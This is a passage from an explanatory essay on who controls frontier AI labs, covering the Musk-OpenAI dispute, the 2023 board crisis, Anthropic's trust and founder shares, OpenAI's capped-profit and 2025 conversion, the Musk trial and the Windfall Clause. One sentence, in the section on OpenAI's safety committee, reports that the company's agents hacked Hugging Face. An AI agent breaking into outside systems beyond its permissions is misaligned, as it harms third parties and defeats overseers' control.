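Musk had apparently argued that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because the company would matter much more than any individual once it was on track to build AGI.

They credited Altman with standing his ground on the long-term control of AGI when they had been ready to ignore it, and said he had been a real counterbalance to Musk. But they could not fully trust his judgement, because they didn't understand what he was trying to achieve. They said his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing, and asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals.

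They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had influenced them, and that this was why they hadn't pressed the question of control.

Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. They could do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a non-profit, but he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to staying. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure. Two days later, however, Zilis reported that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever and wanted ten days away to think. In early 2018, by OpenAI's account, Musk proposed moving the laboratory into Tesla with a billion-dollar budget. The others refused, and he resigned as co-chair in February.

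### Who wanted control

Musk says he paid for a charity and his colleagues turned it into a business. The emails give him some support. His last offer in September 2017 was to carry on with the non-profit, and the others later built a for-profit company. People who supply most of a start-up's money also normally ask for control at the beginning.

OpenAI says Musk wanted a for-profit company as much as anyone, registered one himself and left when he couldn't run it. OpenAI chose which emails to publish, and published them during a lawsuit, but Musk wrote the most damaging passages himself. Both versions could be largely true. Musk could have wanted a for-profit company under his own control and still felt cheated when his former colleagues created one without him.

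On a less flattering view, the people who most feared someone else controlling AGI were also the most confident that they should control it. Musk feared a dictatorship under Hassabis and asked for a majority. Altman proposed in 2015 that a committee including himself decide what was good for the world, and two years later he wanted to be chief executive for reasons his colleagues couldn't understand. Their fear could still be sincere, because anyone who believes that the first AGI will settle humanity's future, and who distrusts the current leader, has an obvious reason to want control themselves.

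The view fits Brockman and Sutskever less well. They wrote that they would give up equity and personal control and make themselves "easily firable" to work with Musk, and they objected to his terms knowing that they might lose their main donor. Still, they had nearly agreed to those terms, and they admitted that money was part of the reason.

The argument was about power over a company that didn't exist yet, so charity law hardly applied to it. The law would have stopped any of the four from pocketing the laboratory's funds, but Musk didn't take control because two people changed their minds while deciding whether to agree.

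### Five days in November 2023

By 2023 the non-profit controlled a for-profit company that did almost all of OpenAI's work. On paper the non-profit's board was very powerful. It could appoint and dismiss the chief executive, and it would decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI. Most directors had to be independent and hold no shares in the company. No investor could elect or remove a director, not even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion. OpenAI told investors that its mission came before their profits and that they would be wise to think of their investment as something like a donation.

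On Friday 17 November, four of the board's six members dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. The four were Sutskever, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University. In a statement, they accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Brockman resigned the same day.

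Microsoft had no vote, but it ran the computers that OpenAI depended on and had a licence to use OpenAI's technology. On Monday it announced it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI laboratory. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed it and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. The employees had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Many probably also liked Altman and were angry that nobody would tell them what he had done.

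By late Tuesday Altman had his job back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the software executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined him. Altman had to accept an investigation, and he stayed off the board until March 2024. The law firm that investigated concluded that the old directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him.

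OpenAI's directors lost even though they had the legal right to do what they did. A charity that runs a hospital keeps the building when its doctors resign. If OpenAI's staff had resigned, the board would have kept the company's name and existing models, but it would have had hardly anyone who could build the next model, and Microsoft owned the computers.

According to the staff's letter, the board told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That is a sensible position for a charity, which has no duty to survive if its survival harms its purpose. But destroying OpenAI wouldn't have stopped its work. The same people would have gone on building the same technology inside Microsoft, which had no charitable purpose and was one of the large companies that OpenAI was supposed to be an alternative to.

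Musk's 2017 remark about the power to leave looks more plausible after this. Hundreds of staff threatening to leave together had more power than the board, and they used it to protect the chief executive. That power may not last, because threats to resign will matter less to both boards and chief executives as AI does more of the research.

The board also made mistakes that another board could avoid. It hadn't secured Microsoft's support or prepared the staff, and it kept its evidence to itself. Toner said months later that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about safety procedures. If the directors had said so on the first day, they might have won. The episode is strong evidence that the power to fire a chief executive isn't enough when the staff and the main supplier can rebuild the company elsewhere, though one badly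 run dismissal can't prove that a non-profit board will always lose.

### A company with a stated purpose

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI before these events and chose a different legal form, the public benefit corporation. Musk registered one in 2017, and OpenAI's business became one in 2025. A public benefit corporation can pay profits to its shareholders, but its directors must also weigh other interests.

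| | Ordinary company | Public benefit corporation | Non-profit charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | Shareholders | Shareholders | None |
| Who may receive the profits | Shareholders | Shareholders | Nobody; they go to the purpose |
| What directors must pursue | Shareholders' interests | A balance of shareholders, people affected and a stated purpose | The charitable purpose |
| Who mainly enforces the purpose | No stated purpose to enforce | Shareholders | Attorneys general |

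In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter as an example. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, refusing would have breached their duty to shareholders because his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation. The directors of a public benefit corporation could also have considered the public's interest.

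Public benefit corporation status protects directors who want to put the public first but does little to constrain those who don't. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic’s massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations*, a Delaware public benefit corporation has to report on its progress only every other year, and only to its shareholders. Shareholders can sue if they think the directors are getting the balance wrong, but the intended beneficiaries can't. This is odd for a company meant to benefit humanity, since the investors most likely to sue will often want more profit. Jill Fisch, a law professor quoted in the same article, said that the meaning of socially responsible AI is "just really contestable", which would make such a suit hard to win whether it sought more profit or more public benefit.

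### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders added a second safeguard because a stated purpose means little if shareholders choose all the directors. Anthropic describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust as five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special share, called Class T, that earns nothing but lets it elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explained the original plan, in which the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. The board has since grown to seven. According to Anthropic, trust-appointed directors became a majority when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined.

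A single vacancy was enough to remove that majority. In October, loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the trust's four board seats had been empty since May. This left three directors from the trust and three others, with Dario Amodei, as chief executive, breaking ties unless he had a conflict of interest. The trustees could have restored their majority by filling the seat. In the same post, loops complained that the agreement governing the trust was not public, so outsiders couldn't check what it allowed.

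Anthropic's structure changed again when it first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, at a price that valued it at about $1.1 trillion. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before the sale, gives the trust general authority to elect and remove a majority of the board. It also gives the seven founders a share of their own, called Class F, with 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the other directors. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a majority of the founders decides how to vote that share, so four people can outvote all other shareholders combined on those matters.

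Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects three of the seven directors outright and nominates a fourth, whom nobody can appoint or remove without the consent of the board's nominating committee. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) counts all four seats as the trust's, though the trust doesn't fully control the fourth. The founders will probably control the nominating committee, and The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, will sit on it. If the trust's three directors wanted to delay a model and the founders' three wanted to release it, the deciding vote would belong to a director the founders could have vetoed.

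The trustees also can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes. They can only choose directors who might. Those directors would be in a similar position to OpenAI's board in 2023, facing a popular chief executive and employees with a lot of money at stake. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the company's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, about $44 million each on average.

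In one respect Anthropic's trust is weaker than OpenAI's old board, because its opponents can lawfully remove it. All seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders can together dissolve the trust, though a single founder who sides with it can block this. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over whether to hold back a model for more tests, founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise their rights. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also concluded that the founders could overrule the trust with the employees' help. OpenAI's chief executive and staff had to threaten to wreck the company to defeat its board in 2023, whereas the same alliance at Anthropic could win by voting.

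There is reason to expect some founders to do so, since they left OpenAI over safety and have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. But each also holds a stake worth more than $20 billion, and a structure meant to restrain powerful people shouldn't depend on those people being unusually good.

Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a group for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan's experience with dangerous drugs and Liddell's in government are useful, but neither man is an AI researcher, so they would have to rely heavily on Anthropic's staff to judge whether a model was safe.

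Mark Levine, who as New York City's comptroller helps oversee its pension funds, objected that the founders' power leaves shareholders no way to hold Anthropic accountable to the public. Investors indeed can't force a change, but the structure was designed to protect the company from them, and they might well have used a stronger vote to demand faster growth. The more serious gap is that no public official has the kind of authority over Anthropic's purpose that an attorney general has over a charity's.

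When most of the founders have gone and their special share lapses, the trust will have the largest say. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover difficult. Anthropic explains that the trustees will still choose their own successors, in consultation with the company. Altman's first plan for OpenAI's board had the same feature, which works only as long as existing members keep choosing good successors.

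## How the need for capital changed OpenAI's structure

By the summer of 2017, when OpenAI had 55 employees, its leaders thought that building AGI would cost more than donors would ever give to a charity. Sutskever explained why in two emails that OpenAI later published.

### Why one large experiment beats many small ones

On 12 June Sutskever told Musk that a laboratory can use a cluster of computers to run many experiments at once or one big experiment quickly. He thought 95 percent of progress came from running big experiments quickly. Many small experiments can show which of several small models learns best, but not what a much larger model could do.

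Hundreds of chips working together could now run an experiment 100 times larger than a single machine could handle, in about the same time. Sutskever estimated that a laboratory now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to be competitive. OpenAI's Dota 2 program already used more than 1,000 processor cores per experiment for one-on-one matches alone. Sutskever wanted ten times as many graphics chips within two months.

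In his email of 12 July he explained why speed mattered. AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train, which he attributed to human psychology. Researchers can't keep everything in their heads and improve on an experiment if it takes longer, and they train a bigger model if it takes less time. The amount of computing a laboratory can do in about a week therefore limits what it can discover, however clever its staff are. He compared this to physics, where nobody can work out how the universe works with too small a particle accelerator.

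Sutskever wanted OpenAI to go from 600 to 5,000 graphics chips as soon as possible. He put the cost at no more than $12 million for the equipment and $5 million to $6 million to run it for a year, which a charity could perhaps have afforded. But OpenAI would still have had only a twentieth of the roughly 100,000 chips he said Google Brain had. Spending on hardware would also have to grow exponentially. He believed AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion of hardware.

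Some of Sutskever's other forecasts were badly wrong, such as his expectation that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years. The $10 billion figure also looks too low, since OpenAI had raised about $175 billion by the time Altman testified in 2026, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a running account of the trial. But Sutskever was right that costs would climb steeply, and anyone who believed him in 2017 had reason to think OpenAI would need to raise billions of dollars.

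OpenAI needed so much capital because it meant to lead the field. A laboratory that only wanted to study safety could have managed with far less. Sutskever's list of what OpenAI had to do began with having the best AI results each year. He also wanted it to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to chips that a start-up called Cerebras was designing. The founders were discussing how to gain this lead less than two years after they had set out to stop one company from pulling far ahead.

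### What donors gave

OpenAI's backers promised $1 billion in 2015. By March 2024, according to OpenAI (2024), the non-profit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, or roughly $135 million in total. Sutskever's $10 billion was about 74 times that total.

Musk stopped his quarterly donations in 2017, during the dispute over control, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, then covered salaries. Altman testified that OpenAI was running "on a shoestring". In 2018 it sought $100 million and raised just under $50 million, as *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* reported. The donors included Hoffman's and Moskovitz's foundations, Amazon's cloud business and Alameda Research, Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm. The non-profit's tax filings, cited in WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), show expenses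 of $51 million in 2018.

OpenAI was short of money, but in December 2018 Altman told Musk that it should have enough for about two years, even with aggressive growth. It could probably have carried on as a charity with about 100 employees, but Musk saw no point in that. Nine days after Altman's message, he put the chance of OpenAI mattering next to Google, without a dramatic change in its resources, at "0%. Not 1%." He wrote that even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough and that the effort needed "billions per year immediately".

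The founders had considered several ways to get the billions they needed. In July 2017 Brockman sketched a path with three stages: a non-profit until the end of the year, a for-profit research and hardware company from 2018, and then a government project, whose date he gave as "??". The founders also considered an initial coin offering, the sale of a new digital currency to the public. Musk refused to support one in January 2018 because he thought it would destroy the credibility of everyone involved.

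Brockman replied the same day that OpenAI should try its best to remain a non-profit, and that its biggest tool was the moral high ground. But he also reported that the possible backers he had been talking to had an appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments".

### The capped-profit company of 2019

A little over a year later, OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, what it called a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and employees could hold stakes while the non-profit's board stayed in control. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their original investment, set at 100 for the first round, and the non-profit would get any returns above that.

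Suppose investors put $100 million into a company of this kind and receive all of its profits until they reach their cap. (This example ignores employees, who also had capped stakes.) A 100-fold cap would limit the investors' returns to $10 billion. The table compares this with a tenfold cap, which would limit them to $1 billion.

| Total profit paid out | To investors, 100-fold cap | To the non-profit, 100-fold cap | To investors, tenfold cap | To the non-profit, tenfold cap |
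|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $5 billion | Nothing | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| $100 billion | $10 billion | $90 billion | $1 billion | $99 billion |

If the company makes $5 billion, its investors get back fifty times what they put in, and the 100-fold cap does not reduce their return. To reach the cap in ten years, an investment has to grow by 58 percent a year. If OpenAI had raised all of Sutskever's $10 billion on first-round terms, its investors could have collected $1 trillion before the non-profit received anything under the cap.

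TechCrunch reported at the time that some people thought the change in structure might make OpenAI no different from other AI start-ups. OpenAI had anticipated this concern in its announcement, saying that if it succeeded, it expected to create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe to investors and employees.

A 100-fold cap on investors' returns would make no difference to a company that merely did very well, so the critics were right about that case. But the founders had worried about a company that had AGI to itself and took a large part of the world's income. In that case, the cap would have sent most of the money to a charity. It was a sensible answer to the worry about income, though it left decisions about the AGI to whoever ran the company.

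Directors of OpenAI's non-profit who held stakes in the company couldn't vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts. In 2022 Altman told Musk that the board could cancel all the equity if safety required it.

Most of the staff moved to the new company, and the charity shrank sharply. Its expenses fell to $3.3 million in 2019. WTOP News found that it received $4,433 in contributions in 2024.

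In 2019 OpenAI said it would focus exclusively on new technology rather than commercial products, and hoped to work out how to earn a return only after creating safe AGI. A year later it was licensing GPT-3 to Microsoft. By 2025 its annual revenue was $13.1 billion, according to Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation*, and it still wasn't making a profit.

### How the cap loosened

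OpenAI negotiated a separate profit cap with each investor. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that gathers the public evidence, quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the multiple was "single digits now", apparently for new investors, down from the original 100. But The Information and The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025.

A cap that starts at 5 and rises by 20 percent a year reaches 31 after ten years and passes 100 in the seventeenth. Investors would hit it only if their returns grew faster than the cap, so it would gradually have become loose.

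The first investors may have been approaching their caps on returns. A stake bought when a company is worth $3 billion is worth 100 times as much on paper when the company reaches $300 billion, unless new shares have diluted it. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion by October 2025. It hasn't published the caps, so outsiders can't tell which investors were close to theirs.

A profit cap also makes a stake harder to sell long before profits reach the cap, because buyers won't pay for profits that will go to somebody else. OpenAI had to keep selling stakes to pay for computers, so the cap was becoming an obstacle to raising money at about the time it might have started to do some good.

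### What Microsoft got for its money

Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, in July 2019, was $1 billion, more than seven times all the donations OpenAI had reported by 2024. Verdict reported that Microsoft's total investment had passed $13 billion by late 2025. OpenAI also moved its computing to Microsoft from Google, the company it was meant to counter. Altman was already arranging the move in December 2018.

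Microsoft couldn't choose OpenAI's directors, but it got a licence to OpenAI's technology, which gave it more leverage in the 2023 dispute. The original licence excluded AGI, which OpenAI had reserved for the non-profit to govern. *Not For Private Gain* pointed out that OpenAI could therefore choose not to sell AGI at all, if that was best for humanity.

A new agreement in October 2025 ended that exception. According to OpenAI (2025), the agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, a panel of independent experts would have to verify the claim. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, 25 times what Sutskever had thought the hardware for AGI would cost.

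### The conversion of October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that the non-profit would no longer control. The non-profit would instead have funded charitable work in areas such as health care and education. The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed OpenAI to change the plan, and in May 2025 it agreed to leave the non-profit in charge.

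OpenAI completed the conversion on 28 October. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation then owned 26 percent, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent. They all hold ordinary shares, whose value can rise without limit, so the profit cap no longer applies.

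In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) presented this as a gain for the charity, which now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". He has a point, because the Foundation can sell some of its shares, which were worth about $130 billion, and spend the money. Its old right to the profits above the cap might never have paid anything.

In the earlier example, a 26 percent share of a $5 billion profit would give the non-profit $1.3 billion, compared with nothing under the 100-fold cap. If the profit were $100 billion, the non-profit would receive $26 billion, compared with $90 billion under the cap.

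More generally, let *K* be the most that all the investors and employees could receive under their caps, and *P* the total profit. Leaving aside a small stake that the non-profit already had, the old structure would have given it *P* − *K* once profits passed *K*. The new structure gives it 0.26*P*, if its share stays the same. The non-profit therefore gets more under the new structure only if *P* is less than *K*/0.74, or about 1.35*K*. Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI hasn't disclosed the caps, so the public can't work out *K*.

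OpenAI therefore exchanged its charity's claim on enormous profits for a share of ordinary ones. This is probably a good deal for the charity if AI becomes a large but normal industry. It is a bad deal if one company's AI comes to earn much of the world's income, which is the case the cap was designed for.

The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. That requires growth of about 17 percent a year. OpenAI described the extra shares as significant but gave no number. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) valued the Foundation's rights to further shares at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025.

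Not For Private Gain warned that the warrant gives the non-profit a reason to prefer speed when caution would be better for the public. This incentive is probably small compared with the one created by the shares themselves, since holding back a model for three months shouldn't make much difference to meeting a target 15 years away.

### Who chooses the directors

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of stock, Class N, rather than through its 26 percent stake. Class N gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and lets it remove them. Under the terms published by the California Attorney General (2025), the company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create other stock whose holders can vote for directors.

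The attorneys general set further conditions. The company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. The Delaware Department of Justice noted that the Foundation's safety and security committee can stop the release of a model even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings but can't be a member of the board.

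On other questions, the directors may balance the mission against profit, which the 2019 structure didn't allow. Not For Private Gain gave lobbying as an example of a decision the stricter rule doesn't explicitly cover.

A bigger weakness is that nearly the same people sit on both boards, so the Foundation's board can't do much to supervise the company's. When the conversion took effect, every Foundation director except Kolter was also a director of the company. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* added that the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the control "is illusory", since there was no evidence that the non-profit had ever imposed its values on the business.

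Kolter testified at the Musk trial that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said nobody had resisted. But OpenAI hasn't explained when or why the delays happened. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public sign that it had its own staff. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the members had heard about the earlier security failures before the company's agents hacked Hugging Face.

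The agreements also required that, by late October 2026, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI hadn't named one by September. It had appointed two new directors to both boards, each of whom runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety", which suggests he doesn't see the Foundation as the company's supervisor.

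### A smaller share of the money

Each time OpenAI sells new shares, existing owners who don't buy any end up with a smaller percentage of the company. Their new percentage is the old one multiplied by the company's value before the sale and divided by its value afterwards. By October 2025, this had reduced Microsoft's stake from 32.5 percent to about 27 percent.

In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion, which valued it at $852 billion including the new money and $730 billion without it. If the Foundation held 26 percent beforehand and bought nothing, its share fell to about 22 percent:

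26 × 730/852 ≈ 22.3

The charity's smaller share was worth about $190 billion, up from $130 billion, because OpenAI's valuation had risen. Dilution gives others a growing part of any future profit, but it isn't a loss to the charity if investors pay a fair price.

New investors don't dilute the Foundation's right to appoint directors, because none of them gets Class N stock. The Foundation could own 5 percent of the company and still choose the whole board. Dilution does weaken its protection against having those directors removed. *Not For Private Gain* found that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove directors, though shareholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

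If every share has one vote and the Foundation holds 26 percent, removing a director against its wishes would take about 90 percent of the other votes. The figure falls to about 85 percent if the Foundation holds 22 percent, and to 74 percent if it holds 10 percent. Investors could remove the directors they most objected to, but they couldn't install their own because the Foundation would still choose the replacements.

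Some of these investors also sell OpenAI computing capacity, so OpenAI, which sought capital to compete with one very large technology company, now depends on several. Amazon promised $50 billion in the March round, $35 billion of it subject to conditions, and Verdict reported that OpenAI agreed in return to use two gigawatts of computing capacity based on Amazon's chips. Nvidia, which makes most of the industry's chips, invested $30 billion. Neither company can choose directors, but the board would find it hard to make a decision that both opposed.

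### What the Musk trial left open

Musk's lawsuit could have undone much of this. He sought more than $150 billion in damages, according to Mondaq's *When Timing Controls The Outcome*, and asked the court to reverse OpenAI's change into a for-profit business. OpenAI answered that he had donated money rather than invested it and had known about the for-profit plans.

The trial began in Oakland, California, in April 2026. The jury was advisory, so the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, didn't have to follow its verdict. On 18 May the jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and she adopted their finding. He could sue only over harm that occurred after a cut-off date, which International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* put between August 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim.

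OpenAI sent Musk its announcement of the capped-profit company before publishing it in March 2019. His only comment was to ask OpenAI to be explicit that he had no financial interest in the for-profit arm. This helps explain why the jurors decided quickly.

The court therefore never decided whether the for-profit company and the deal with Microsoft had broken any promise attached to Musk's gifts. The evidence is mixed. Musk's side told the court he had insisted that OpenAI remain "essentially" a philanthropic endeavour. OpenAI then published notes of the September 2017 call, in which he had asked how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor". He evidently wanted a company with a charitable purpose. The capped-profit structure fits that description fairly well, and better than the 2025 structure, which lets investors earn without limit.

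Musk called the verdict a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His company xAI went to that court over the summer in a separate case about data centre trade secrets. To win his case against OpenAI, Musk would have to overturn the finding that he sued too late and then prove that OpenAI did something wrong. The attorneys general weren't parties to the lawsuit and can enforce their conditions whatever its outcome.

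### Plans for a stock-market listing

Three weeks after the verdict, on 8 June, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed an S-1, the document that American regulators review before a company sells shares to the public. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public* that the company expected the news to leak and so was "just announcing it". Wehner (2026) noted in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that it hadn't settled on a date.

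The date of OpenAI's IPO has since moved into 2027. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees this in August and added that it could happen sooner if the business kept growing, according to ПРАЙМ's *Разработчик чат-бота ChatGPT OpenAI готов провести IPO в 2027 году* (2026), a Russian report that draws on Reuters and CNBC. Asked in November whether OpenAI would go public the following year, Brockman said he thought so.

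OpenAI has gone back to private investors in the meantime, and they have become more careful. It had hoped to raise $30 billion or more at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. By early November it had received $11 billion at $1.25 trillion, and expected at most $20 billion from the whole round. CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* puts the original target valuation at $1.5 trillion. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March and needed more by the autumn, so it can't easily ignore what investors want.

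A stock market listing would give OpenAI access to far more investors. It would also require the company to publish details it has kept private, probably including the terms of the warrant.

In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers, and the safety committee's right to block a release, would survive a listing. OpenAI can't reduce the rights of the Class N stock without the Foundation's consent, and the Foundation must give the California attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting. The attorney general could use that time to go to court. But the agreement with California also leaves the Foundation's board to decide whether to give up the Class N stock altogether, and nearly all of the board's members are also directors of the company that would go public.

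## Sharing the proceeds

OpenAI's profit cap, which it dropped in 2025, was a way of sharing extraordinary profits, but it was only an arrangement between one company and its investors. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) designed a promise that any AI company could make to share such profits.

A windfall clause is a contract in which a company agrees, well in advance, to give away a rising share of any extraordinary profits it makes. The money would go to a separate body, called the distributor, which would spend it for the benefit of humanity. The distributor would be the other party to the contract, so it could sue if the company didn't pay.

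### Promising money that may never exist

O'Keefe and colleagues thought AI companies could promise away a large share of any enormous future profits without feeling much poorer, because such profits were unlikely. They imagined a company in 2019 with a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from AI from 2060 onwards. If it did earn that much, it would owe $488 billion a year forever under their payment schedule.

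To work out what this promise would cost in 2019, they took 10 percent off each payment for every year of waiting, which is about the return that investors in internet software companies expect. In billions of dollars, the whole series of payments comes to

488 × 0.9^41 / 0.1 ≈ 65

A 1 percent chance of owing $65 billion has an expected cost of about $650 million. That is roughly 60 percent more than the drug company Gilead, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave in cash that year.

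The low expected cost also helps make the promise lawful. Directors of American companies must act in the company's interest, but courts usually accept gifts that might benefit the company, and they judge a decision by what the directors knew when they made it. In a shorter version of the paper, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) compared the clause with the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors had recently valued the company at $100 million. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That sum would have been absurd pay for running a small start-up, but granting the options was reasonable when nobody knew how large Facebook would become.

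The promise gets more expensive as the windfall gets closer. If the imaginary company had a 5 percent chance of earning the same profits in ten years' time (figures invented for illustration), the promise would cost $85 billion by the same calculation, about 130 times as much. For this reason, O'Keefe and colleagues warned in 2020 that time was running out.

### What a company earning $2 trillion would owe

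The clause compares a company's yearly profit, before income tax, with the output of the world economy. The company pays a higher rate on each successive slice of profit, as people do with income tax. O'Keefe and colleagues offered their rates as an illustration and expected better ones to follow.

World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, so a profit of $2 trillion would be about 1.7 percent of it.

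| Profit as a share of world output | The same slice in dollars | Rate | Owed on a $2 trillion profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | First $120 billion | 0% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | Next $1.08 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | Next $10.8 trillion | 20% | $160 billion, on the last $800 billion |
| Above 10% | Everything above $12 trillion | 50% | Nothing |

The company would owe $170.8 billion, or 8.5 percent of its profit. That is about $21 for each person on Earth. Taxing the whole profit at the American corporate rate of 21 percent would raise $420 billion.

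The 1 percent rate is close to what a typical large American company already gives to charity. The company starts paying it well before any windfall, so that it gets into the habit and can't easily argue later that it never meant to be bound. It keeps at least half of any extra profit, so it never gains by earning less.

Measuring profit against world output keeps ordinary growth from triggering the clause, but it also means that a company owes less on the same profit as the world economy grows. If AI doubled the world economy and the company still earned $2 trillion, it would owe only $17.6 billion. The schedule also collects much less from a few large companies than from one giant with the same total profit. A single company earning $4.8 trillion would owe about $731 billion, while four companies earning $1.2 trillion each would owe $43 billion between them. A clause for an industry with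 several leaders would need lower thresholds, or would have to add their profits together.

In 2020 only Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, earned enough to reach the 1 percent rate, and O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that would have reached the 20 percent rate. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to EconoTimes, and the company would owe nothing even if all of that were profit.

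### Ways of not paying

A company that owed $171 billion a year would have a strong reason to avoid paying, perhaps by moving its profits to a subsidiary that hadn't signed. O'Keefe and colleagues replied that the clause could bind the parent company and count the profits of all its subsidiaries, wherever they earn them. Paying the money out to shareholders first would be illegal, because a company can only pay dividends from what is left after its debts. Selling the AI to a company outside the agreement wouldn't help much, because the sale price would count as profit.

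The last reply holds only if the buyer pays what the AI is worth. Suppose insiders think a small research unit has a 30 percent chance of producing the windfall, and nobody else has noticed. The insiders could have the company sell the unit cheaply to a business they own, years before there are any profits to share. The distributor would find it very hard to prove what it had lost.

A company can also avoid profit openly, by spending all its revenue on research and computing. It then has nothing to share, though it may become more powerful every year. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted to leave companies room to reinvest, partly because a company that large would affect world economic growth. But the clause therefore has the least effect on a developer that reinvests everything to stay ahead.

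Enforcement is harder still, because any company with large obligations would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world. It could outspend the distributor in court, or bribe or threaten officials. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested choosing courts with wide reach, making the company pay the distributor's lawyers, and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in a lawsuit. This last measure is the closest their proposal comes to sharing the AI itself. They admitted that no contract can preserve the rule of law on its own.

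The clause could also put the more public-spirited developers at a competitive disadvantage, because investors might prefer a company that hasn't promised away part of its future profits. O'Keefe and colleagues thought a company could hand over shares instead of cash and remain free to sell new shares with a stronger claim on the profits. This would help it raise money, but the new investors would be paid before the public. If a company needs money as often as OpenAI does, there could be little left for the public.

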